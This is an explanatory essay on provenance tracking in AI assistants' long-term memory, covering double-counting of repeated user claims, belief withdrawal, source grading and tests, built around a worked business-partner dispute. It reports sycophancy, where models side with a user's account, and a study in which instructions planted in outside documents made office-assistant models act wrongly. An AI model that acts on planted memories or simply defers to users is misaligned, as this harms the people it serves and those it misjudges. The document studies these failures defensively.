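Models can learn to infer things about users by imitating correct Bayesian reasoning. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes training models to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained this way to recommend flights after watching a user choose. Gemma 2 9B matched the ideal recommendation 84 per cent of the time after this training, and 69 per cent after training on the user's true choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such skills carry over to new subjects. But each flight choice was a new observation, so these models did not have to recognise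 copies of earlier evidence.

For LQET to work on stored beliefs, the memory system would have to supply their lineage and some estimate of the user's reliability. A personal assistant usually lacks such an estimate, and LQET did worst when these numbers were unfamiliar. In LQET, evidence roots are either the same or distinct, whereas some memories overlap only partly.

Even perfect lineage might not be enough. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions where every memory was accurate and relevant. Adding the memories still cut accuracy from 96.0 to 77.3 per cent, and whenever a right answer became wrong, the new answer followed the memory. In one example, an assistant correctly remembers that a user is a cardiologist. This should affect how it explains a treatment, but not which treatment it recommends for a patient whose test results suggest a non-cardiac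 problem. The questions came from benchmarks designed to provoke such failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

Training on what users like would not necessarily help either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two replies a user will clearly prefer, one written with memories of the user and one without. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time, based on judgements from 87 people about replies to their own questions. Using its predictions as a reward could discourage needless personalisation, since these users often preferred the reply without memories. But a user who is sure that her partner is a thief may prefer the reply that agrees with her.

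Training against pressure seems more likely to transfer to the deference that memory produces, while LQET seems more likely to transfer to the double counting. A developer could try to combine them by adding another comparison to LQET's loss. The model would score the same stored reports twice, once with the user asking whether her partner is hiding money and once with an accountant asking, and the loss would penalise any difference between the two scores. The developer would still need training examples that correctly mark which of the user's remarks repeat an old observation and which add a new one, like the invoice in her sixth chat.

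## Memory systems that record where each belief came from

A model that has learned to discount copies still needs a way to identify which records are copies. The memory system has to note this when it writes each record, because comparing their wording later may not reveal it.

### What a record must hold

Suppose the user sees a low balance on 3 March and writes, "I might be wrong, but I think he's hiding money". The assistant summarises the chat that evening. The system could store these fields with the summary to make it traceable.

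| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | User suspects her business partner of hiding money | The text that the model will read |
| Original wording | "I might be wrong, but I think he's hiding money" | Preserves the hedge |
| Speaker | The user | Separates her claims from the assistant's |
| Date | 3 March | Shows what came before what |
| Parent records | Her message, which is based on the balance she saw | Leads back to the evidence root |
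| Transformation | Summary | Separates copying from inferring |
| Confidence | Low | Keeps the doubt if the wording changes |

Parent records are the most useful because software can trace any two records back through them and check whether both reach the same evidence root. Speakers and dates help where a link is missing. For example, if the assistant suggested on 10 March that the partner might have a second account, and the user mentioned such an account on 17 March, she may have got the idea from the assistant.

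The transformation matters because a summary can't add evidence about the partner, while an inference may draw on the model's general knowledge and may be wrong. The confidence should change only when new evidence arrives, because raising it at every retrieval would count the system's own activity as evidence.

Existing designs have some of these fields. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, give each record a time, a source, a parent, a mark for whether it is still valid, and a count of how often the system has used it. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, store each item's origin (such as a dialogue, a document or an inference), its creation time, and a pointer to its evidence. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) stores verbatim passages and derived claims as different types of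 record, and requires every claim to link to its origin.

A summary of two chats needs two parents, so a single parent field is not enough. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) allows any number. In its example, a user mentions a new door code on Monday. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. If Φ (phi) is a set of records and Anc(o) is everything that record *o* descends from, the set together with all its descendants is

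Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

The door code is then stored in the original message, the summary, the fact and the profile, and a user who wants it removed has to delete it from all four.

The example also shows a problem with coarse lineage. The fact about the door code has every message from Monday as a parent, because the system can't determine which of them the model used. This is a cautious approach for deletion, but software that counted roots would treat all of Monday's messages as support for the door code, including any complaint about the business partner.

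### One accusation from writing to correction

Writing is the hardest stage to get right. *Forget the Lineage* treats a user's message as a source with no parents. The assistant's two summaries of the accusation would correctly trace back to the user's messages, but her five remarks in five chats would count as five separate roots. The software can't detect that all five are based on one low balance.

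The assistant could supply that link by extracting her reason along with her claim, or by asking whether she has found anything new. If she gives no reason, the system should mark the root as unknown instead of assuming a fresh observation, as David did with the bakery.

When the system summarises her message, it should record the message as the summary's parent and keep her hedge. When she next asks about her partner, the system may retrieve the message, the summary and a weekly profile. It can trace all three to the low balance and mark them for the model as sharing one root. If the assistant's reply mentions the suspicion and the system saves the reply, it should list the retrieved records as the new record's parents. Without those links, the reply would look like a new report.

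The system then adds the bank statement as a new root that counts against the accusation. The statement doesn't settle the matter, so the system needs to keep both and record that they conflict. If she later finds the missing money in another of the firm's accounts, the system has to withdraw the original root instead and re-examine whatever came from it.

### Stores that overwrite and stores that keep the conversation

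Many memory products don't keep enough information to show where a belief came from. As Zhu and Wu describe it, Mem0 compares each new fact with similar stored ones and then adds, updates or deletes an entry, leaving no history of the old value. Memobase keeps only current values and deletes the raw messages after processing them. Mastra's memory keeps a running log of observations and deletes outdated ones when it rewrites the log.

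Overwriting helps prevent circular reporting in one way, because a system that updates the existing entry each time the user repeats her accusation has one entry after five remarks instead of five. But the invoice she mentions in her sixth chat may get lost in the same entry, and nobody can later check whether the entry began as an observation or a guess.

Agent Zero Memory stores raw material, such as chats and files, separately from what it derives from that material. When a fact is corrected, the system keeps the old fact and adds the correction with its own date. The model may cite only records that it opened while answering. If any claim in the answer lacks support from one of those records, the model must decline to answer.

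Software can stop a model from citing a record it never opened, but the model can still misjudge whether an opened record supports the claim. Zhu and Wu therefore overstate the rule's effect when they write that it makes fabrication "structurally excluded". A stored entry saying that the partner is a thief would also satisfy the rule, unless someone traced the entry back to its evidence.

The design even creates a new way to count the same evidence more than once. It builds a timeline, a graph of people and events, and a set of documents from the same history, searches all three at once, and merges the results into one answer with a single confidence. One remark can therefore contribute to the final answer through all three. The step that combines their confidences would have to check whether the results came from the same remark.

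The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Zhu and Wu report on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two standard tests of memory for long conversations.

| System | What happens to an outdated fact | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero Memory | Stays, with the new fact beside it | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Mastra | Deleted in a rewrite | 94.9 | – |
| Mem0 | Overwritten or deleted | – | 92.5 |
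| Memobase | Overwritten | – | 75.8 |
| Zep | Stays, marked as invalid | 71.2 | 75.1 |

These scores do little to show whether keeping lineage helps. Agent Zero Memory's lead over Mastra is about four of LongMemEval's 500 questions, and Zep, which also keeps old facts, comes last on both tests. The rivals' figures come from separate evaluations with different set-ups. Zhu and Wu did not test their system without the citation rule or one of its three stores, so how much each contributes is unknown.

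The tests also mainly measure whether a system can find the right fact, and a memory store can do that well even if it counts one remark as seven separate ones. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their survey that evaluates the whole chain from source to final answer.

### One record for each lineage

Li and colleagues tested the effect of copies directly. For each of 190 questions, they stored an old answer borrowed from a different question and later added the right answer as a verified correction. In one version, the system stored the old answer once. In another, it also retrieved that answer six times. In a third, it also wrote a new copy after each retrieval.

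Reading alone did no harm, as DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 98.4 per cent of the questions correctly in the first two versions and never gave the old answer. With the six copies, its accuracy fell to between 64 and 68 per cent across four memory systems, and it gave the old answer 20 to 23 per cent of the time. The copies still crowded the search results after 30 further queries in which the system wrote nothing. The benchmark made the copies itself, so these figures measure how much harm copies can do once they exist, not how often assistants create them.

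The researchers' remedy has three stages. First, the software groups records that come from the same source and puts only one from each group in the prompt. It favours relevant and reliable records, with a small penalty for those the system has often written or retrieved. Second, it excludes old records that a verified correction has replaced. Third, it tells the model to prefer verified facts and checks the answer against them. Li and colleagues also tested the stages separately. The percentages below are averages over the versions with and without copies.

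| What the software did | Correct | Gave the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 82.5 | 10.6 |
| One record per group | 65.1 | 9.5 |
| Kept out corrected records | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| Both of these | 63.7 | 1.2 |
| Both, and preferred verified facts | 91.2 | 3.1 |
| All of these, and checked the answer | 92.0 | 2.8 |

Keeping only one record per group made answers much worse and barely reduced the number of outdated ones. The rule limits how many copies the model sees, but the record it keeps may be out of date, and those it drops may contain useful information. Most of the improvement came from telling the model which fact was verified. The full method reached 100 per cent with A-Mem and Mem0, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the verified fact was the answer to the question.

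The full method lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 per cent when the correction was missing or unreliable. It also lowered accuracy on travel planning, where the model had not been giving old answers, from 78.5 to 69 per cent. On shopping and medical questions, where old answers were common, it raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

The quarrel over the business partner has no verified answer. For a claim like that, it would probably be better to present the distinct details from all the related records under one root than to pick one record and discard the rest.

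### Withdrawing a root

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it, where each reason is a list of other beliefs. The program labels a belief "in" while it has at least one valid reason and "out" when it has none. When someone withdraws a belief, the program rechecks every belief that depends on it and updates the labels.

Suppose the assistant holds these five beliefs, and then the user finds the missing money.

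| | Belief | Based on | After A is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Money is missing from the firm | The low balance | Out |
| B | The partner is hiding money | A | Out |
| C | The partner can't be trusted with the accounts | B | Out |
| D | The shop's lease ends in December | The landlord's letter | In |
| E | The user should not renew the lease with her partner | C and D | Out |

The graph of these beliefs is the chain A → B → C → E, with a second arrow from D to E. If an accountant had separately found forged invoices, B would have another reason, so B, C and E would stay in.

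Suppose the system had once used C, its general distrust of the partner, as a further reason for B. B and C would still support each other after the system dropped A. Doyle's system avoids this with what is essentially a ban on circular reporting. It requires every belief to have a chain of reasons that doesn't run in a circle, so it would give up both B and C.

In 1986, Johan de Kleer proposed a version that labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. All seven reports about the partner would have the same label, a single set containing the low balance. A claim that the accountant also supported would have two sets in its label. An assistant could therefore count the separate bases for a belief without tracing it back to its sources. But these sets are not necessarily statistically independent. Support in both systems is also all or nothing, so neither can express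 how much a bank statement should lower confidence.

Withdrawing the accusation also shouldn't erase the fact that she made it. The assistant removes "The partner is hiding money" but keeps "on 3 March she suspected her partner", which is still true and may help it understand why they stopped speaking in April.

Language-model assistants rarely do any of this reliably. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a test of five memory systems, none of which enforced withdrawals in every case. Two could return both the withdrawn record and its replacement and ranked the withdrawn one first, though one of them, Mem0, did so only after the testers overrode its default filter.

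Correcting a wrong fact in an assistant's memory can leave behind conclusions based on it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on them. The system corrected each wrong fact 20 steps later. Models answered 90.7 per cent of the affected questions correctly when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6 per cent when the system removed it. On a public benchmark with real-world facts, keeping a conclusion that an update had made false cut one model's accuracy from 92.1 to 55.3 per cent.

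After a fact was corrected, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from it were wrong, because many had enough support from elsewhere. Chae and colleagues therefore asked whether a system needs the full lineage to find the wrong ones. They had a model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following these links reached about half of the derived conclusions, but 95 to 100 per cent of those that needed repair. The same number of links chosen at random reached only about two-thirds of those that needed repair.

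The partial record works because it nearly always contains a set of parents that guarantees the conclusion whatever the others turn out to be, which the researchers call a certificate. A record that kept only the parents whose change alone would reverse the conclusion did worse, reaching 83 to 85 per cent. For example, if a rule needs at least two of four facts to be true and three are, no single change would reverse the conclusion, so such a record would contain no parents.

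These shortcuts are safe for repair but risky for counting independent conclusions. If a system leaves out a parent because a conclusion didn't need it, two conclusions that share that parent may look independent. Leaving out parents also saved little in practice. Having a model identify the links took about 100,000 tokens per simulation and saved about 2,500 at most, while having ordinary software log them took 384 bytes. The software could do this with so little overhead because every conclusion followed a known logical rule, and nobody has such a rule for whether a partner is trustworthy.

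### Rules in software instead of text

A memory system can put each belief's lineage in the prompt and rely on the model to use it, or it can enforce rules based on lineage in software that the model can't overrule. Several researchers prefer enforcement because some models ignore written labels. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches on six models and measured the downsides of enforcement.

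Each model worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. It learned details such as suppliers' payment accounts, some from the user and some from outside documents. Fifteen genuine details came only from outside documents, where an attacker had also planted 30 false details or instructions. In the first condition, memories carried no record of their origin. In the second, the model saw labels marking each memory as trusted or untrusted. In the third, the software also refused to pay money or send data based on an untrusted memory until the user confirmed it.

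The middle columns show how often a planted item led to a wrong action. The last two show how enforcement affected ordinary requests in runs with no attacker. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No labels | Labels only | Enforced | Detail lost | User had to answer or confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
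| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Labels were almost enough for four of the models. When both a trusted and an untrusted memory were available, the models chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The labels failed when only an untrusted memory was available, and Llama 4 Maverick then used it almost every time. Its remaining 5 per cent failure rate under enforcement came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten.

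With enforcement, all six models completed 86 per cent of ordinary requests without involving the user, down from between 89 and 100 per cent. The six results are identical because of how Motwani built the test. Fifteen of the 105 requests were the first to depend on a detail from outside, and each required one exchange with the user. Some of those details were already missing when the request came, because untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions. The assistant remembered the user's answer and never had to ask again.

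Labels without enforcement led to more questions from the careful models. In that condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70 per cent of requests on its own. The system merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same topic, and the merged record took the lower grade and the earlier expiry date. The model then treated the user's answers as untrusted, and 80 of its 155 exchanges with the user were about information the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted records separate fixed this.

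Recording lineage also made it possible to repair the memories. When Motwani withdrew every document with a planted item, none of those items remained in the labelled memories, while 67 to 93 per cent remained in the unlabelled ones. Because the labels covered whole sessions, the withdrawal could also have removed true details from the same sessions. Motwani did not measure how much legitimate information was lost.

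These results come from one artificial workload, with simple attacks and a simulated user who always knew the right answer. The rules also protect against a danger other than circular reporting. They trust the user's statements, so they would give the accusation against the business partner the highest trust label and treat the bank statement as an untrusted document.

When the user approves a detail from an email, the system saves it again as the user's own statement. That is sensible for a payment account, but in a dispute it would make the email's claim appear to have two sources. A safer record would keep the email as the original source and note separately that the user approved the detail.

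Software can also control payments more easily than the opinions a model expresses. It can refuse a transfer, remove duplicate records from the prompt, or count a claim's roots and give the model the number, but it can't easily stop the model from agreeing with the user.

### What users can see and delete

The three large assistants show users only part of where a memory came from. ChatGPT lists the sources behind a reply and lets users mark an item as not relevant. Claude links to the old chats it refers to, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* doesn't describe a link from a saved memory to the chat it came from.

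Gemini adds the label "Previous chats" to replies that used earlier conversations, though Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Google promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it took from connected apps.

All of this concerns which stored items contributed to a reply, and none of the companies describes a feature that traces those items to a common observation. A user who saw five chats and two memories listed under an answer about her partner might reasonably take them for seven independent sources, even if they all came from one observation.

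Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude may not delete the memories saved from it. To delete both together, the system would need a link between each memory and its source chat.

Deleting a memory but keeping the chat it came from can fail too. A ChatGPT user can select "Don't mention this again", but this leaves the original source in place. If a user turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats separately from its memory, so a deleted topic may still turn up there. Google warns that when a user deletes an email from a connected app, Gemini's replies may take days to reflect the change.

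## A source-grading scheme for user memories, worked through

A memory system that tracks lineage well can trace seven reports to one low balance, but the assistant still has to decide how much to trust the user on each subject. The user is the best source on whether she likes vegetarian food, but a much weaker one on what her business partner does when she isn't there. The scheme below adapts the Admiralty Code's letters and numbers to reflect this difference. It is an illustration assembled from existing ideas, not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

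### What a user is in a position to know

An assistant rarely has a record of how accurate its user has been, so the system bases its initial grade on how well she could know what she claims.

| Claim | Example | What her word is worth | Starting letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences, feelings and beliefs | "I prefer vegetarian dinners" | It nearly settles the matter | A |
| Facts about her own life | "I've run the shop since 2019" | She is usually right, but a record can override her | B |
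| Other people or the world | "He's hiding money" | It depends on how she knows | F |
| The assistant's stored inferences | "She is learning French" | She hasn't said it | None |

As in the original code, an F means that there is no basis for judging the source. A user who was present gets a B for what she saw and heard. For example, a user who says that her manager shouted at her in an empty office is an eyewitness to the shouting, but not to the manager's motives.

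Philosophers call the special standing of people's statements about their own minds *first-person authority*. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, observes that listeners presume a speaker is right when she says what she believes or wants, but not when she says what someone else believes or wants. He attributes the difference to the fact that a listener has to work out what a speaker means, and could hardly begin without presuming that she generally knows what she means.

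Davidson gives the example of a person who claims to have noticed that a house is on fire. She has special authority on whether she believes the house is burning, but not on whether it is, and only partial authority on how the fire caused her belief. The user's statement "I think he's hiding money" divides in the same way, into a claim about her partner (F) and a claim about her own suspicion (A). If she adds that the low balance made her suspicious, she is making a claim about what caused her belief.

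The cause matters because the system relies on her explanation to find the evidence root. People are often wrong about what caused their beliefs and choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among identical products. Their choices apparently depended on the products' positions, but they said they had chosen on quality. Wilson later accepted that such findings concern only unconscious causes. Still, a user might sincerely say the low balance made her suspicious when her suspicion had started with a quarrel the week before, so her explanation gets a B rather than an A.

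Davidson also rejects comparing this authority to an eyewitness's. An eyewitness who turns out to be prejudiced or short-sighted loses credibility, but a person keeps a special claim to be right about her own attitudes even after a mistake. So in the scheme, a user keeps her A grade even if she once said she wanted a steak and then didn't enjoy it.

Barz's *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority* quotes two examples that the philosopher Casey Doyle uses to illustrate the difference. If a friend says Tom is upset about a baseball result, and you know Tom doesn't follow baseball, you can reasonably disbelieve the friend. But if a friend who never drinks coffee says "I want a cup of coffee", you should believe it unless you can explain how the friend has gone wrong, for instance by being drunk or wanting to fit in.

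Barz replies with the case of Ralph, a professor who says he believes men and women are equally intelligent but consistently treats women as less intelligent. We can tell Ralph's statement is false without knowing whether he is lying or deceiving himself. Barz doubts that any exact statement of first-person authority is both true and philosophically interesting. An assistant needs only the rough difference, though Ralph's case is a good reason not to treat an A grade as proof. If a user says she trusts her partner but checks the accounts every night, the system should store both facts without overwriting either.

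### Rules for assigning and changing grades

The system grades a user's reliability separately for each subject, because always being right about her train times isn't evidence that she judges her partner accurately. Separate letter grades also make it harder for someone to build trust with accurate trivia and then use that trust to get one important falsehood accepted.

A claim gets a 1, "confirmed", only when a second evidence root supports it and the two roots' errors are unrelated. Unlike a bare "B1", the record names both roots, so the system can remove the 1 if either fails. Most of what a user says about herself can therefore never rise above a 2. This does no harm, because an A2 is enough for an assistant to book a vegetarian restaurant.

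A stored inference never raises a grade, whether the claim is the assistant's or the user's. To apply this rule, the system has to identify who made the claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) gives a workable test in its instructions for a model that labels the origins of memories. The model should attribute a claim to the user only if she states the complete claim or explicitly endorses it. If the claim began as the assistant's suggestion, inference or wording and she didn't endorse all of it, the model should attribute it to the assistant.

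This test keeps the assistant from treating her silence as agreement, but it misses ideas she picked up from the assistant, such as her partner's second account. The system therefore also has to search the assistant's earlier replies for those ideas.

The assistant should record the speaker when it writes the memory, because a model's later judgement of who said it may be unreliable. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that corrective signals systematically reversed one model's decisions about where statements had come from. The paper warns against treating such a model's judgement as independent evidence of a statement's origin, however confident the model is.

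The system keeps hedges and stores "she believes he is hiding money" separately from "he is hiding money", but models may confuse beliefs with facts. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?". The correct answer is always yes. The models said yes only 48 per cent of the time when X was false and the verb was "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", apparently because many of them checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. Telling them not to check facts raised this to 81 per cent, and telling them to check lowered it to 37 per cent.

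An assistant could make the same mistake with the bank statement and deny that the user ever suspected her partner, because the suspicion now looks wrong. The prompt should explain that a belief entry records what she believed, without forbidding fact-checking in general. Nguyen and Salim warn that their instruction could also suppress legitimate corrections, and they tested only single questions about claims that were clearly true or false.

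Finally, grades expire. First-person authority covers what someone wants or believes now, so a preference from last March is only evidence about today's. After a period that depends on the subject, perhaps a year for a home city and a day for a mood, the number reverts to 6, "truth cannot be judged", and the assistant asks before relying on the claim. Only a new observation restarts this period, so retrieving the memory doesn't extend it.

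### Seven reports and a bank statement, graded

Suppose the user makes five remarks about her partner between 3 and 31 March. On 10 March the assistant lists several possible reasons for the low balance, including a second account. The claim being graded is that the partner is hiding money, and the table shows its grade after each record arrives.

| Date | Record | Evidence root | Grade | What the system does |
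|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Remark: "I might be wrong, but I think he's hiding money" | Low balance | F6 | Stores her hedge and her reason |
| 3 March | Summary of that chat | Low balance | F6 | Links it to the remark as a copy |
| 10 March | Remark: "I still think he's hiding money" | Low balance | F6 | Notes that she still suspects him |
| 17 March | Remark: "He's hiding it in another account" | Low balance | F6 | Traces the account to the assistant's suggestion |
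| 24 March | Remark: "He's definitely hiding money" | Low balance | F6 | Notes that she is now certain |
| 28 March | Summary: "Her partner's financial misconduct" | Low balance | F6 | Rewrites it as "She is certain that he is hiding money" |
| 31 March | Remark: "You know he's hiding money" | Low balance | F6 | Doesn't count it as the assistant's view |
| 2 April | Bank statement with no payments to the partner | The account's transactions | F4 | Lowers the number |

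The grade stays at F6 through all seven reports because none of them adds a new original source or anything to compare the accusation with. The bank statement provides a comparison, and it gets an A for what passed through that account. But it can't rule out another account, so the accusation is graded 4, "doubtfully true", rather than 5.

The claim that she suspects her partner starts at A2 on 3 March. Each later remark is new evidence of her state of mind, but it only repeats the accusation and adds no evidence about her partner. By 24 March the assistant can be confident that she is certain, but the accusation's grade has not changed.

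Many models respond little to a label alone, so the prompt should also give the grade in words. For example, it could say, "Doubtful. The only sign of missing money is one low balance that the user saw in March. A bank statement shows no payments to the partner from that account." This takes up little more space than the seven records it replaces, and it contains no copies for the model to count.

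### Whether to confront him

On 3 April she asks whether she should confront her partner. A good answer might read:

> I'd ask him about the balance before accusing him of anything. You've been worried for a month, and a balance that low is a good reason to check, but it's the only sign we have that money is missing. The statement you uploaded shows no payments to him, though it covers just one account. I was the one who suggested a second account, and neither of us has seen one. Could you ask him to go through the March payments with you? If he can match them to invoices, that should mostly settle it. If he refuses, or they don't match, I'd take the books to an accountant. Have you noticed anything else since March?

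Here the assistant accepts what she says about her worry and the balance, and withholds judgement only on the partner. It also tells her where the second account came from, which she may have forgotten.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", but should help the user think it through. The answer above goes further and gives advice, but only to take a step that requires little effort and is easy to undo. If it didn't mention how strong the evidence was, she would think that a month of conversations had added up to good evidence.

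The opposite mistake is common. When Anthropic examined sycophancy in conversations about relationships, one frequent pattern was Claude agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, in conversations about conflicts, a sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic one did and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective.

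Asking her to imagine the partner's side would probably not help much. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between couples, cites a set of 25 experiments in which people understood others more accurately after asking them for their perspective, but not after trying to imagine it. A dishonest partner can lie when asked, so the answer suggests going through payments and invoices together.

### One source, many repetitions and a helpful brother

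Sometimes only the user could know whether a stored memory is correct. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people remember things and live independently. It points out that nobody can look up what someone said in the user's kitchen. The user can't reliably check it either, because the assistant is there to make up for a failing memory. The assistant therefore stores a pointer to the origin of every record, and the paper measures whether it declines to answer when it should, as well as whether its answers are correct.

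In the grading scheme, a claim with only one possible source stays at 2 or below, and the assistant presents it as something the user said on a particular day. The assistant can still act on the claim, but it needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If a user says that she is allergic to peanuts, the assistant should avoid peanuts without asking for a doctor's letter, since she only misses one dish if the claim is wrong. It needs stronger evidence before treating her business partner as a thief, because she could lose the business if that claim is wrong.

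Repetition can be real evidence when the claim is about a preference. A user who asks for vegetarian restaurants on ten evenings over six months shows that her preference is stable, which her first request could not show. Two philosophical accounts help explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGeer argues that saying "I want to go to the beach" commits a person to act accordingly, so people partly make their statements about themselves come true. Lawlor argues in *Elusive reasons* that such statements carry authority partly because they reliably express the attitudes that govern a person's later choices.

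On either account, her later choices are a good check on what she says she wants. But the system should count only choices she made freely, not dinners at restaurants the assistant picked for her.

Suppose the user forwards an email from her brother, who writes that the partner "has obviously been stealing". The email has a different author and may be more detailed than anything she has said. The assistant should ask how he knows. If she told him, the email is another copy and the grade stays at F4. If he saw the partner take cash from the till before she mentioned her suspicion, he supplies a new root and the number should improve. If he noticed the partner acting nervous after she told him, his observation is new but her story may have shaped it, so it can't justify a 1.

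*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A shopkeeper wants to know whether her bank account counts as a business account. Two people at the bank tell her it does, but her accountant has a printed summary that classifies it as personal. A majority vote would favour the two bank employees, but they may have read the same screen. The paper's preferred answer is to keep both claims and ask the bank for a written statement.

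### When stored memories conflict and nothing settles it

The shopkeeper's case is one of 541 that Yang and colleagues wrote so that the stored memories don't support a single answer. Sources may disagree, the user's preference may depend on a circumstance that the question leaves out, or the user may keep switching between two habits.

Simple rules do badly on these cases because they always choose one of the conflicting memories. Choosing the most recent memory fails when the user has already switched back and forth three times. In the cases where a preference depended on circumstances, a majority vote was tied 28 per cent of the time and within one memory of a tie 72 per cent of the time. Always trusting the official record fails too. In one case, a clinic's record lists ibuprofen as unsafe for a child, but her mother says that the paediatrician recommended it and suspects that the clinic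 mixed up two patients. Pharmacy records show repeated purchases of ibuprofen, but these prove only that the family used it. The assistant should send the mother back to the paediatrician before anyone gives another dose.

Letter grades alone can't resolve such a conflict. The clinic and the mother might both deserve a B, and averaging their claims would make no sense. The system should store both conflicting claims, with their sources and a note of what would settle the conflict.

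Many memory products lose this information. Letta kept the complete conflict in 92 per cent of the cases, Mem0 in 69 per cent, and A-Mem and MemOS in fewer than half. An assistant that receives only one side will give an answer that fits that side but doesn't address the conflict.

Even with every memory in the prompt, the five models that Yang and colleagues tested were better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it. The best scored below 15 out of 20, and all five did worst at asking for the missing information. The researchers then had models choose an action before writing a reply: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask a question, suggest a check, wait, or propose a reversible trial. This made Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o recommend more cautiously, but brought little overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still committed to one side in 40 per cent of the cases where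 sources disagreed. Language models graded all these replies, so small differences in the scores mean little.

Suggesting a check is the best response to the quarrel over the business partner, and to most other conflicts between what a user says about someone else and what a document shows. When a preference depends on circumstances, it is usually enough to ask a question such as "Is this dinner for work or for family?"

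### When the user is right

Suppose the partner really is stealing, through an account the user has never seen. On 2 April the assistant grades her accusation as doubtful, and she is furious, with some justification. The grade is still reasonable, because it describes the evidence the assistant has, not what the partner has done. But a scheme that protects innocent partners will sometimes delay a user who is right, and developers should reduce those delays where they can.

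Part of the downside comes from how the assistant expresses doubt. It has no reason to question her worry, her honesty or what she saw on the screen, all of which she knows far better than it does. It should state the gap in the evidence once, not each time she mentions her partner. It should also tell her what would change its mind, such as the March invoices, so that she has something to check.

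The assistant also has to update the grade promptly when new evidence arrives. If she returns with an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, the invoice is a second root, and the grade should improve from 4 to perhaps 2. It shouldn't be a 1, because only she has examined either piece of evidence, and she was looking for proof of theft. An accountant who independently reviewed the books and found the same thing could confirm the claim.

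A user may also resent the question "How do you know?", especially about something painful. The assistant doesn't need to ask it about everything. If she mentions a rude neighbour, the system can mark the root as unknown. The question is worth asking when she is about to act on the claim and the action could seriously harm her or someone else.

### Four tests and their pass conditions

A developer could test the scheme by changing one thing in the memory store at a time. After each change, they would open a new chat and ask how likely it is that the partner is hiding money.

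| Test | Change to the memory store | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Add six reworded copies of the accusation, with new dates | The probability changes no more than it does between identical runs |
| New evidence | Add the bank statement, or the false invoice | The probability moves in the right direction, and the odds change by about the same factor with seven copies in store as with one |
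| Retraction | The user reports finding the money in another of the firm's accounts | Every conclusion that depended on the missing money is gone or has a new grade, while the record that she once suspected him remains |
| Opinion only | Add that she is convinced, with no new evidence | The probability stays the same, whether she or an accountant asks |

The tester has to run all four tests, because an assistant that never changed its estimate would pass the repetition and opinion tests. The tester should also compare the assistant's ordinary advice with the probability it gives, since the two may differ.

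The retraction test needs questions about more than the accusation, such as whether she should renew the shop's lease with her partner.

The opinion test is the hardest to set up fairly. A user's opinion normally carries some information, because she may have noticed things that she hasn't mentioned. The tester therefore has to put everything the user knows in the store beforehand and tell the assistant that the record is complete. Her opinion then adds no evidence, so any rise in agreement is deference. The user should be right in half of the test cases, so that an assistant can't pass by disagreeing with everyone. The tester should also include some questions about the user's preferences, where her opinion should change the answer. If an assistant recommends the same restaurant to her and to the accountant regardless of what she has said about food, it is ignoring her preferences.
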